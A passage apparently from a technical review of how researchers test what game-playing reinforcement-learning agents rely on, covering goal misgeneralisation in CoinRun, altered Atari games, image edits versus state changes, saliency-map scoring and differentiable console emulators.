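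This result is easier to interpret than the one in Pong, because the agent was still playing well. It dodged obstacles and got to the end of levels it had not seen before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They also give a formal definition. Let τ be the path an agent takes through the altered game. One possibility is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule d that doesn't aim at anything. The probabilities of the path under the two possibilities are

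p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R,
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible rules d,

where η is how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the agent play. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little of the intended reward in the altered game while p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The same quantities show which goal best fits the behaviour, since the probability of R given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R). In practice these sums are very hard to compute. Langosco and colleagues did so only for a small grid world, and for CoinRun they judged the agent's goal from its behaviour.

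Moving the coin can show that an agent is not seeking it, but the agent could still be trying to move right or looking for the tall wall that stood beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues concluded from further experiments that the policy had learned to move right. They also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different stand-in for the coin, based on location. A saliency map of that estimate could therefore suggest a goal that the agent does not act on.

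How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether the agent is pursuing it, because the coin may just be in the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this calculation implied, so they may not have ignored it completely. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

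Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to look for the colour more than the shape. The colour and shape explanations predict different destinations, and an agent that was merely confused would have no reason to favour either.

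### Whether the altered game is just harder

In Pong, by contrast, the main evidence is a lower score, which can also result from the altered game being harder. The Amidar test has the same problem. An agent that uses the right cue may also do badly because the game is unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that earlier tests on more difficult versions of games could not distinguish reliance on a wrong cue from poor adaptation.

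They therefore look for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for people. If people keep their scores and the agent does not, they argue, the agent must have learned to play for the wrong reasons. The first HackAtari paper had used a different control, training new agents on the altered game. With the lazy opponent in Pong, these agents averaged 18.1, slightly more than agents trained and tested on the ordinary game. This is strong evidence that the lazy opponent does not make Pong harder. In Boxing, agents trained on the ordinary game fell from 90.9 to 1.9 when limited to one arm, while agents trained with one arm reached 82.2. People also did worse with one arm, so judging by the human scores alone, this change would have seemed to make the game harder.

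#### Agents and people in the 2025 study

The 2025 study covers 17 games and 32 variations. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, although some of those with object-based inputs had only 40 million. Each agent then played 30 games of every version without further training. The researchers used the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that a few exceptional games do not dominate. They calculated the change in performance as

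change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the original game, M′ is its score in the altered one, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A change of −100% means that the agent has become no better than random. For the DQN agent in Pong, the formula gives (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or about −86%.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The final data cover 128 people, who each played only one game.

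People scored higher on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version has extra police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pacman, where the maze is different. Most agents lost much of their performance. IMPALA did best among those that learn from ordinary game images, but even its performance fell by more than half in 10 games. The readable agents with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 games, but they receive a list of objects, so they do not have to recognise anything in an image.

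The table gives some of the scores, with the original game first:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
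| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The most striking case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road. With all the cars stopped, the player has almost nothing to do but walk. People doubled their score in this version, but the PPO agent's score fell by about three quarters, while the IMPALA agent still played well.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its training algorithm, partly because IMPALA held up better than the other agents. The main text says every agent except IMPALA used the same small network, but the appendix says PPO had an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network alone cannot explain IMPALA's advantage over PPO.

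#### How good the human comparison is

The human scores are more convincing in some games than in others. In Freeway, the confidence intervals for the two versions are far apart. In Boxing, people scored slightly below random play in both versions, yet the formula above counts the change as an improvement of about 53%. In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, so their scores had little room to fall. The retrained agents are much better evidence than the human scores that the lazy opponent makes Pong no harder.

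Everyone also played the altered version last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement could be due to learning. Having half of the participants start with the altered version would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the alteration. The paper also reproduces a page of instructions for Freeway that told participants all the cars had stopped, a warning the agents did not get.

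Some changes are also hard to interpret because they remove the agent's source of points. Agents in Kangaroo tend to score by fighting enemies and neglect the joey they are supposed to rescue, so removing the monkeys leaves them with nothing to punch. In the first HackAtari paper, even PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys and coconuts scored 0, because they never reached a reward to learn from. A score of zero here is evidence about the agent's goal, much as in CoinRun, but not evidence that the agent used a misleading cue.

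### Unfamiliar images and the right cue

The HackAtari controls deal fairly well with the objection that the altered games are harder, but less well with the objection that they are unfamiliar. A person who sees a red ball for the first time still knows it is a ball, but a network may have learned to detect the ball partly by its brightness, so changing the colour can make the ball hard to detect.

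In Breakout, a PPO agent that scores 391 must be using the ball, since no agent could return it that often by accident. When the researchers coloured the ball and paddle red, the agent's score fell to 4, although people did as well as before. A better description of this failure is that the agent had used the right object but could no longer recognise it, not that it had been playing for the wrong reasons, as the HackAtari argument implies.

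Another result supports this description. A version of PPO that received masks showing the objects' positions but not their colours scored 259 with the usual colours and 256 with a red ball and paddle. The agent played well once it could locate the ball. Recognising a ball by its brightness could still count as a shortcut, but it is a different fault from watching the opponent instead of the ball and needs a different remedy.

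The effect of a colour change can also depend on the agent and the colour chosen. Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents lost almost all their reward when the bricks in Breakout changed colour, but the DQN agent in the HackAtari study scored 144 with red bricks and 123 with the normal ones. DQN agents usually receive greyscale images, so two new colours that look equally odd to a person may change the agent's input by very different amounts.

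The lazy opponent is a better test than a new colour because the ball and both paddles look the same and only their arrangement changes, with the opponent's paddle often far from the height of the ball. But an agent rarely sees that arrangement in ordinary play, and it could in principle disrupt a network that mainly follows the ball. The lower score shows that the agent's play depends on what the opponent does, but not that the agent goes where the opponent's paddle is.

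A more specific test could start from copies of a saved moment when the ball is moving toward the agent. The researcher would keep the ball's path the same, set the opponent's paddle to a different height in each copy, and record where the agent moves its own paddle. If the agent is inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, it should move its own paddle higher when the opponent's is higher. If it is following the ball and is only disturbed by the opponent's unusual position, it may miss more often, but its errors should not correlate with that position.

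## Editing the image when the state cannot be changed

In an observation-only environment, a researcher can't move the opponent's paddle in Pong, but can edit the screen image to show the paddle somewhere else and give that image to the agent. This works because the network's output depends only on the pixels it receives. Editing images requires no knowledge of the game's memory, and it also works on recorded play. The drawback is that the edit doesn't affect the game, which continues from its original state.

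### How to move an object in an image

To move an enemy, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Find the enemy. In old games, every copy of an object looks the same, so the template matching that Iyer and colleagues used for object saliency usually works. For a small picture t of the enemy and a screen x, the mismatch at each location is D(i, j) = Σ [x(i + a, j + b) − t(a, b)]², where the sum runs over the pixels (a, b) of the small picture. The enemy is where D is closest to zero.
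2. Cut it out along its outline. A rectangular cut would take some of the background with it.
3. Fill the hole with whatever the game would have drawn behind the enemy. On a plain background, this is a single colour. Otherwise, the researcher can copy the same patch from another frame in which nothing was there.
4. Paste the enemy into its new place, behind any objects that the game draws in front of it.
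5. Make the same change in every frame of the stack. A moving enemy is in a slightly different place in each frame, and shifting every copy by the same distance preserves its speed and direction.
6. Run the network on the original and edited stacks and compare the outputs.

Template matching fails when an object's appearance varies. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) outlined the objects in game screens with Segment Anything, a program that divides a picture into parts. They had found that object detectors trained on photographs did badly on games, and most detectors return boxes instead of outlines. Segment Anything doesn't name the objects it outlines, so they labelled them by hand.

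Many agents receive a shrunken, grey version of the screen. It is better to edit the full-sized frame and then shrink it, because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and an enemy pasted into the small version would have sharper edges than the game's own enemies. Cutting an enemy out and pasting it back in the same place is a quick check of the editing program, because the network's output should stay exactly the same.

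### When a repainted image is as good as a changed state

Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher with access only to the images could have made every change in their Breakout study by editing pixels. They don't work out when editing the pixels is equivalent to changing the state, but the answer follows from their causal graph.

Suppose that the game had gone differently and passed through the states s′ₜ₋₃, …, s′ₜ. The simulator would have drawn each of them, and the network's output would have been

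z′ = f(F(s′ₜ₋₃), …, F(s′ₜ)).

A researcher who repaints the frames instead obtains

z̃ = f(x̃ₜ₋₃, …, x̃ₜ).

If every repainted frame x̃ₖ is identical to F(s′ₖ), the two lines are the same calculation, so z̃ = z′. The action probabilities and any saliency map computed from the stack will also be the same.

This argument holds only if the network has no memory beyond the frame stack. An agent with memory retains information from earlier, unedited frames, so the researcher would have to repaint every frame since the game began and rerun the agent on them.

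The frames in a stack must also be consistent with each other. The game might be able to draw each of four frames separately, but if the ball jumps across the screen between two of them, no possible game history contains all four. Image editing can be better than state editing here, because it can show a moved enemy in its new position in every frame of the stack, whereas changing the state mid-game makes the enemy appear to leap.

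The equivalence holds for one step. After a real change of state, the game continues with

s′ₜ₊₁ = T(s′ₜ, a′ₜ),

where a′ₜ is the action the agent chose in the new situation. After a change to the image, it continues with

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, a′ₜ).

The agent responds to the edited image, but the game computes its next state from the original state. To continue the experiment, the researcher would have to paint the next image, F(s′ₜ₊₁), by working out what the game's rules would have done to the edited scene, which for most edits amounts to writing a simulator.

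There is an exception for latent factors that don't affect anything else. Divide the state into the edited factor e and everything else, u. If the rule for u does not involve e, so that

uₜ₊₁ = Tᵤ(uₜ, aₜ),

the rest of the game unfolds just as it would after a real intervention. The researcher only has to paint the new value of e into every frame.

The displayed score in Amidar is such a factor, as long as it doesn't affect play, for example by earning the player an extra life. A researcher could therefore repeat all of Atrey and colleagues' changes to the score by painting digits on the screen. If the painting starts with the first frame, this also works for agents with memory. In ALE, painting has an advantage over editing the stored score. The reward is usually the change in score, so editing the stored score could distort the reward the researcher is trying to measure.

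Atrey and colleagues needed only one step of Breakout because a saliency map describes a single moment. If the game continued after the image was edited, the ball would fly through bricks painted into the image and bounce off real ones that the agent could no longer see. Tosch and colleagues' test, which counted the steps an agent took to hit the last brick in a column, would therefore be impossible with edited images.

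Moving an enemy in the image causes a similar problem in Amidar. The researcher could keep painting the enemy next to the player. But the player could walk through the painted enemy unharmed and then die by running into the real one, which the repainting had hidden. Edits like this therefore can't be used to test whether the agent survives.

Some edits remain valid for part of a rollout. In Pong, the opponent's paddle can't affect the ball while the ball is travelling towards the agent. So the test that sets the opponent's paddle to different heights during that time and records where the agent moves its own paddle also works if the opponent's paddle is moved only in the image.

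| Edit | Over one step | Over a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the bricks in Breakout | Same as changing the state | Wrong once the ball reaches the wall |
| Overwriting the score in Amidar | Same as changing the state | Same, if the score does not affect play |
| Moving an enemy in Amidar | Same as changing the state | Wrong once the player touches the real or painted enemy |
| Moving the opponent's paddle in Pong | Same as changing the state | Same until the agent returns the ball |

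The table applies when the repainting is perfect and either the agent has no memory beyond its frame stack or the researcher has also repainted all the earlier frames.

### Early tests in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders

The extra pellet that a Ms. Pacman agent left uneaten, and the inverted formation that a Space Invaders agent failed to clear, come from Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They had designed an agent, i-DQN, whose network stores 20 "keys" for each action. Each key has a fixed value, chosen at random between −25 and 25 before training. The network compares its encoding of the current screen with the keys, and the Q-value of an action is the average of the key values, weighted by how well each key matches:

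Q(x, a) = Σ wᵢ(x, a) · vᵢ.

Another part of the network can turn a key back into a picture. This gives a rough idea of the screens on which the agent expects, say, a return of 25 from moving right. In Ms. Pacman, these pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, so Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised Pacman's positions. But predictions of the agent's actions based on the pictures were right at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine actions, so the suspicion was worth testing directly.

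The agent ignored the extra pellet and was extremely confident in its first few actions, judging by the weights on its keys. Annasamy and Sycara took this to mean that the network's encoding of the screen probably didn't include the pellet. They had trained the agent for only 10 million frames.

They call the altered scenes "environment states", while Atrey and colleagues describe them as manipulations of the pixel input. The difference matters little for the pellet. A pellet does nothing until Pacman reaches it, so a painted one can test whether the agent turns towards it just as well as a real one. The difference does matter for the inverted formation. If the ships had only been painted upside down, the agent's shots would still have hit or missed the ships in their original places. The agent's failure to clear the ships is therefore good evidence of a fixed strategy only if the game itself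 contained the inverted formation.

### The closest image that changes behaviour

In these tests, researchers make a change and look for its effect on behaviour. They can also choose a behaviour first and search for the smallest change that would produce it. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed a theory of such changes that covers people, animals and neurons as well as machines.

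Their main example has two hidden switches. One puts a vertical bar in an image and the other puts in a horizontal bar. The behaviour T becomes more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar, and also if the switch for the vertical bar is on. The vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour just as well as the horizontal one does, but painting a vertical bar into an image has no effect. Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for an edit that changes the image to i and leaves the hidden variables h alone. The difference between watching and editing then looks like this:

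- **Watching:** P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h | i)
- **Editing:** P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h)

A person can learn about the hidden switches by watching the image, but not by editing it. For an agent without memory, a given image leads to the same action probabilities whether it was observed or edited in, because the frame stack is the only thing in the game that affects the agent's action. Anyone can therefore find the effect of a whole image by running the network on it. The distinction matters for agents with memory, because earlier events affect both the current image and what the agent remembers.

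Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause C by sorting images into classes that have the same effect on the behaviour. In the example, C records whether there is a horizontal bar. A manipulator function then takes an image i and a desired class k, and returns the most similar image in that class:

M(i, k) = the image j with C(j) = k that minimises d(i, j),

where d measures the difference between two images.

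The theory assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not itself visible in it. This is reasonable for a game, where the screen shows the results of earlier actions but not of the agent's next one. Chalupka and colleagues call the choice of the distance d crucial. They used the ordinary distance between pixel values. A proper intervention on C should not change any other feature that predicts the behaviour, such as the vertical bar. The manipulator function does not check this, and choosing the closest image only makes such changes less likely.

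In practice, a neural network has to learn C from examples. Chalupka and colleagues used the network to produce altered images, checked how the behaviour actually responded, added the results to the training data and retrained it. In the experiment with bars, the share of alterations that failed fell from almost 40% at first to about 6% after 20 rounds.

They also altered handwritten digits and asked people what they saw. These alterations grew larger as the success rate improved, whereas in the bar experiment their size stayed about the same throughout training. The program had to change whole pen strokes to make people read a 9 as a 0. The smaller changes it made first often changed its own network's answer but not a person's.

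This matters when the method is applied to an agent, because the closest image that changes the agent's action could be the original with faint noise added. Such an image would reveal a weakness of the network but nothing about its strategy. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much has changed in a game. In Breakout, moving the ball across the screen changes far fewer pixels than shifting the entire wall slightly. The definition of M also doesn't require the result to be an image the game can draw. A researcher could add that requirement by searching only among images F(s), but this would take access to the rendering function, which is missing in an observation-only environment.

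### Generated counterfactual images

A generative network trained on recorded play partly solves this problem. It learns what the game's frames usually look like, which helps keep the search close to images the game could draw. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues extended the method they had introduced in 2019. In one example, a Space Invaders agent was about to move left and shoot. The generated frame lacked one enemy, and on that frame the agent would have moved right.

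Their system has an encoder E, which compresses a frame s into a short code, and a generator G, which redraws the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities π. Training minimises the average of

‖G(E(s), π(s)) − s‖²,

the squared difference between the redrawn frame and the original. On its own, this training did not work. The code contained everything needed to redraw the frame, so the generator ignored the action probabilities, and changing them did not change the picture.

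Olson and colleagues solved this by training a third network to predict the action probabilities from the code, and training the encoder to make those predictions inaccurate. This pushes information relevant to the agent's choice out of the code, so the generator has to get it from the action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the system changes the agent's internal representation of the frame to make the desired action more likely. The generator then redraws the frame using the new action probabilities. Another network keeps the altered representation similar to real ones, because changing it too freely produces unrealistic images.

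The Contrastive Explanations Method, an earlier method from image classification, had filled its Atari frames with snow-like artefacts. Olson and colleagues tested the realism of their own frames by asking people whether each one came from the game or from a generative network. In a second study, people who weren't experts in machine learning identified a flawed agent more effectively with generated frames than with no explanation or with the most similar real frames from the game. The researchers concluded that the generated frames were realistic enough to be useful.

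These studies show that the pictures can help people, but they are weaker evidence that the game could have drawn those pictures. A person might not notice an enemy two pixels out of line, but the network might respond to it. The game can draw any real frame used for comparison, but even the most similar one may differ from the original in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters.

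Few other methods existed at the time, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One was GANterfactual-RL, which adapts StarGAN, a network that translates images from one category to another, and needs no access to the agent's internals. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that the method changed the agent's decision more reliably than the earlier method did, while altering less of the image and taking less time. The explanations also significantly improved people's understanding of different agents' strategies. But they did not help participants judge how far to trust the agents, and participants were not satisfied with the explanations, possibly because some images had unnatural artefacts.

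A researcher could also use a diffusion model, now a standard way to generate realistic images, as the generator. It would probably leave fewer artefacts, but it could still draw a convincing scene that the game's rules don't allow, such as a Breakout wall with half a brick missing.

A generated counterfactual can suggest why the agent's action changed, but it cannot isolate the cause when the frame changes in several ways at once. If the new frame lacks an enemy and the agent's ship is slightly further left, either change could be responsible for the new action. The researcher can test each change separately by editing the original frame twice, once to remove the enemy and once to move the ship.

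### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers also edit images to grade saliency maps. If a map is faithful, the pixels it marks as most important should affect the agent's output the most. To test this with a deletion score, researchers erase pixels from most to least important and record the probability of the agent's original action after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded probabilities. A low score is good because the probability fell quickly. For an insertion score, they start with a fully erased image and restore the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

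Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. All five alter the image and measure the network's response, but they do so in different ways:

| Method | How it alters the image | How it scores a region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a square patch with one colour | Drop in the Q-value of the chosen action |
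| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues' method) | Blurs a circular patch | Half the squared change across all Q-values |
| RISE | Darkens random parts of the image, many times | Average Q-value, counting images more if they leave the region visible |
| LIME | Blacks out random combinations of segments of similar pixels | Weight of each segment in a simple model fitted to the results |
| SARFA | Blurs a patch, in Atari games | Change specific to the chosen action |

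SARFA is meant to ignore changes that affect all the actions alike. It calculates Δp, the fall in the probability of the chosen action, and K, which is 1 if the relative probabilities of the other actions stay the same and smaller if they change. The saliency is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is high only if both numbers are high.

Huber and colleagues used insertion rather than deletion because they felt deletion was too similar to the way these methods make their maps. A method that finds important regions by blacking them out has an advantage on a test that also blacks them out. For each of 1,000 states per game, they started with a fully altered image and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image.

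They also used separate measures for the Q-value and the advantage, A = Q − V, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. They found that the best saliency method for explaining an agent's choice of action was not necessarily the best for explaining its estimate of how well the game was going. A map that scores well on Q-values could therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know why an agent turned left.

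Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings to do well on insertion, so a high score partly shows that the settings suit the test. In an earlier version of the study, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. This tuning makes the comparison between methods fairer, because no method is held back by badly chosen settings.

### How the choice of fill affects the score

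To erase a pixel, the researcher has to replace it with something. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a constant colour can add unwanted information. For example, a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that a photograph contains an elephant. Huber and colleagues used two fills, black and random noise, because earlier work on image classifiers had found that the fill strongly affects the score. They reasoned that black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so using it is much like deleting an object.

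Zuo and colleagues chose a different fill for each game. Their method, VisionMask, trains a network to produce a mask m for each action, with values near 1 for the pixels that matter and near 0 elsewhere. It then gives the agent the image

s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m),

where r is the fill. In Super Mario Bros. and the racing game Enduro, r was the background colour of the current scene. In Seaquest, it was a picture of the empty sea and the background of the oxygen bar. It was plain blue in Ms. Pacman, black in the shooting game VizDoom and grey in the driving simulator Highway-env.

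They also tried four fills on Super Mario Bros.:

| Fill | Agent chose the same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5 | 20.4 |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7 | 16.8 |
| Average colour | 97.6% | 54.5 | 18.2 |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9 | 25.0 |

A black fill has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. A likely explanation is that large black areas disrupt the agent whichever pixels they cover, so the probability of its original action would fall quickly during deletion and recover slowly during insertion. Blurring leaves some information in place, which could explain why it has the worst deletion score. The table isn't enough to confirm either explanation, because VisionMask also uses the fill during training, so each row describes a different set of masks.

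The deletion scores in the table differ by up to 8.2 points depending on the fill. In the paper's main comparison on the same game, RISE scored 18.9, VisionMask 20.4 and Explainer, which also learns its masks, 23.6. These three scores differ by at most 4.7 points, so the ranking of the methods could easily depend on the fill.

The first column also favours VisionMask over methods not designed for this test. In the main comparison, the agent chose the same action on 95.9% of images masked by VisionMask, but only 16.9% of those masked by Greydanus and colleagues' method. VisionMask trains its masks to preserve the agent's choice when r covers everything else. Greydanus and colleagues measured the effect of blurring one small patch at a time, and their maps can show that effect accurately without including everything the agent needs to choose the same action.

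### Images that the game could not have drawn

An Atari screen has 160 × 210 = 33,600 pixels, each in one of 128 colours, so there are 2²³⁵²⁰⁰ possible screens. The console's 128 bytes of memory can be in at most 2¹⁰²⁴ different states. A few other parts of the hardware also affect the picture, but a game can still draw only a tiny fraction of all possible screens. So an edit that ignores how the game draws its images will usually produce an image the game could never draw.

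Pong always draws the ball with sharp edges, so no game state produces a blurred one. Greydanus and colleagues meant the blur to create uncertainty about the ball's location, but the network was never trained on blurred balls, so it may not respond as if the location were uncertain. It could respond as if the ball were missing, or in some way that has no simple description.

Suppose that x is the original image, x̃ is the image with an enemy masked, and x⁻ is what the game would have drawn if the enemy had not been there. The measured change in the network's output is then

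z(x) − z(x̃) = [z(x) − z(x⁻)] + [z(x⁻) − z(x̃)].

The first bracket is the effect of the enemy. The second is an error caused by the unnatural image. This error can be positive or negative, so it might make an unimportant enemy look important or cancel the effect of one that matters. Insertion and deletion scores are especially prone to it because about half of the images on each curve are mostly fill.

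Zuo and colleagues edited the image seen by an agent playing Seaquest, whose submarine had a full oxygen tank and was about to dive. When they erased half of the oxygen bar, the agent stayed at the surface instead. Seaquest often draws half-full bars, so if the erased part was filled in to match the bar's background, this edit was close to setting the oxygen to half for one step. The change in behavior is good evidence that the agent's decision to dive depended on the bar.

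In Enduro, researchers erased most of the road, and the agent steered left instead of right. They concluded that the bend in the road had made it turn right. That is plausible, but Enduro always has a road, so an agent might steer either way when most of it is missing. A better edit would replace the road with one that bends left, copied from another frame. If the agent then steered left, the road's direction would be a much more convincing explanation.

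In Toybox, a researcher can measure the error directly by removing the enemy from the game state, drawing the scene to obtain x⁻, and comparing the network's outputs for x⁻ and the masked image. A researcher who has only images can repeat the test with several fills. If a result appears with a black fill but disappears when the true background shows through, the fill probably caused it.

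## How the tests themselves are checked

A simulator gives researchers the true position of every ball and enemy, but not the reason for the agent's moves. Atrey and colleagues could shift the bricks in Breakout exactly as they intended, but they still had to infer from the resulting maps what the network had learned. If the conclusion from such a test is wrong, the simulator doesn't reveal the mistake. Researchers can check how far to trust a test by trying it on a case where the answer is already known.

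### Agents with a planted reason

Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by giving some agents a way to cheat. They drew a row of hint pixels at the top of each frame, encoding the action a strong "expert" agent was most likely to take, and trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. A control group had the same training but with random values in the hint pixels, so its agents had to look at the game itself.

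Training stopped after 3 million frames in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. By then all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

The maps also helped students identify the more robust agent. The researchers showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, although seeing the agents a second time may have helped a little.

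This was an easy case for a saliency method, because the hint pixels never move and give the answer outright. The agents also may not have relied on the hints alone. The ball helps predict the expert's move too, and in some frames the cheating agents' maps highlighted both the ball and the hints. Either the agents were also using the ball, or the maps were wrong about it. Showing the trained agents false hints would help settle this, since an agent that relies only on the hints would follow the false ones.

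Hiding something from an agent gives a firmer answer. In the user study by Olson and colleagues, the flawed Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship. Redrawing the ship elsewhere can't change this agent's action, so a counterfactual image that moves the ship contains an irrelevant change. In the examples they show, their generated images never move the ship, while the most similar real frames often show it in a different place.

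An explanation method that never moved the ship for any agent would also pass this check, so the check needs a comparison with a normal agent. *GANterfactual-RL* makes this comparison for two methods. In its examples, both sometimes move the ship for the normal agent, but neither moves it for the flawed agent, even when the new action is the complete opposite of the old one.

Researchers who write a model by hand know what information it uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that a trained, imperfect model may not follow the known facts about synthetic data, so it pairs its data with handcrafted models. A researcher testing Pong agents could similarly write two short programs, one that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle. A sound test should tell them apart. Passing would not prove that the test also works on a trained network, which may combine cues in ways that nobody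 would program.

### A console whose workings are fully known

Another approach is to try explanation methods on a complicated machine that people already understand. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, the MOS 6502. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, the methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor is organised. The Atari 2600 runs on a cheaper version of the same chip. In June 2026, Maier, Bayer and Krauss presented two emulators of the whole console that let researchers also try gradient-based methods on it.

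An ordinary emulator has no useful gradients. It works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny change to an input usually changes nothing, and the derivative is zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues therefore give such operations a "hard" version, which is exact, and a "soft" version, which is smooth. When the console reaches a conditional jump, for example, the hard version moves δ places through the program if the condition holds and stays on course otherwise. The soft version moves by gδ, where

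g = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz)).

Here z is 1 if the console takes the jump and −1 if it doesn't, and α controls how sharp the switch is. The emulator combines the two versions as

output = soft + stop(hard − soft),

where "stop" means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of the output is exactly the hard value, because the soft terms cancel. The gradient is that of the soft version, because a constant contributes nothing. With α = 6 and a jump of 10 places, the soft value is 9.975 and the bracket is 0.025, so the output is exactly 10. The gradient with respect to z is about 0.15 instead of zero.

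Reading from memory needs a different device. The emulator writes the byte at address a as a sum over all addresses,

Σ [i = a] · rᵢ = rₐ,

where [i = a] is 1 for the right address and 0 for every other. This returns the usual byte, and its gradient is 1 for that byte and 0 for the rest, which lets a researcher trace a pixel back to the memory behind it.

The emulator therefore plays the real game, and only the gradients are substitutes, known as surrogate gradients. Maier and colleagues compared both emulators with XITARI, the one DeepMind released with its DQN agent, by running a fixed sequence of actions in each of 64 games. All 128 bytes of memory and every pixel matched in every frame of all 64. This is a much stricter standard than the similar learning curves used to check rewritten games, though it covers only the situations that those sequences reached. (One of the emulators is called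 JAXTARI. It runs the original cartridge programs and is a different project from JAXAtari, the suite of rewritten games that is now called JAXtari.)

As a demonstration, the researchers calculated how the joystick affects the screen in Space Invaders 35 seconds after the console starts. Pushing right moves the cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole-number column, so the plain gradient through that number is zero everywhere. This would suggest that the joystick has no effect. The researchers then replaced this step with one that blends neighbouring columns, and all of the resulting gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. They also ran the reverse calculation, to find which joystick inputs would move the cannon to the right. The gradient was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and 0 for up and down.

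The example shows that a gradient can be zero even when there is a real effect. It is weaker evidence that surrogate gradients can be trusted in general, because the researchers knew which step was losing the gradient and repaired that step.

The machine whose workings are known here is the console, not a trained agent. Maier and colleagues make this clear, and they do not rank any explanation methods. Connecting an agent to the emulator would solve half of the problem. The effect of a latent factor s on the agent's output z would be

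∂z/∂s = ∂z/∂x · ∂x/∂s.

The second term describes how the console draws the image x, and researchers can check it against the known wiring. The first term depends on the agent's network, and researchers still have no correct answer to compare it with.

### Scoring an explanation against measured effects

Where nobody knows the network's reasons, researchers can at least measure how much each object matters and score an explanation against that. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, did this for image classifiers with computer-drawn birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. They redraw a bird without one part, record how far the network's score for the correct species falls, and repeat this for the other parts. They then compare the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation:

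SD = ½ + ½ · (average ρ),

where ρ is the rank correlation for one image. A score of 1 means that the two orders always agree, 0.5 that they are unrelated, and 0 that they are always reversed. If an explanation of one bird swaps the second and third most important parts and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training images so that the altered birds would be familiar to the network. The same score would work in Toybox, where a researcher can delete the enemies one at a time and compare the changes in the agent's output with a saliency map, but an agent trained on an ordinary game would not have been prepared for these deletions. Hesse and colleagues also point out that deleting single parts treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which may not be true.

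### Cues that can replace each other

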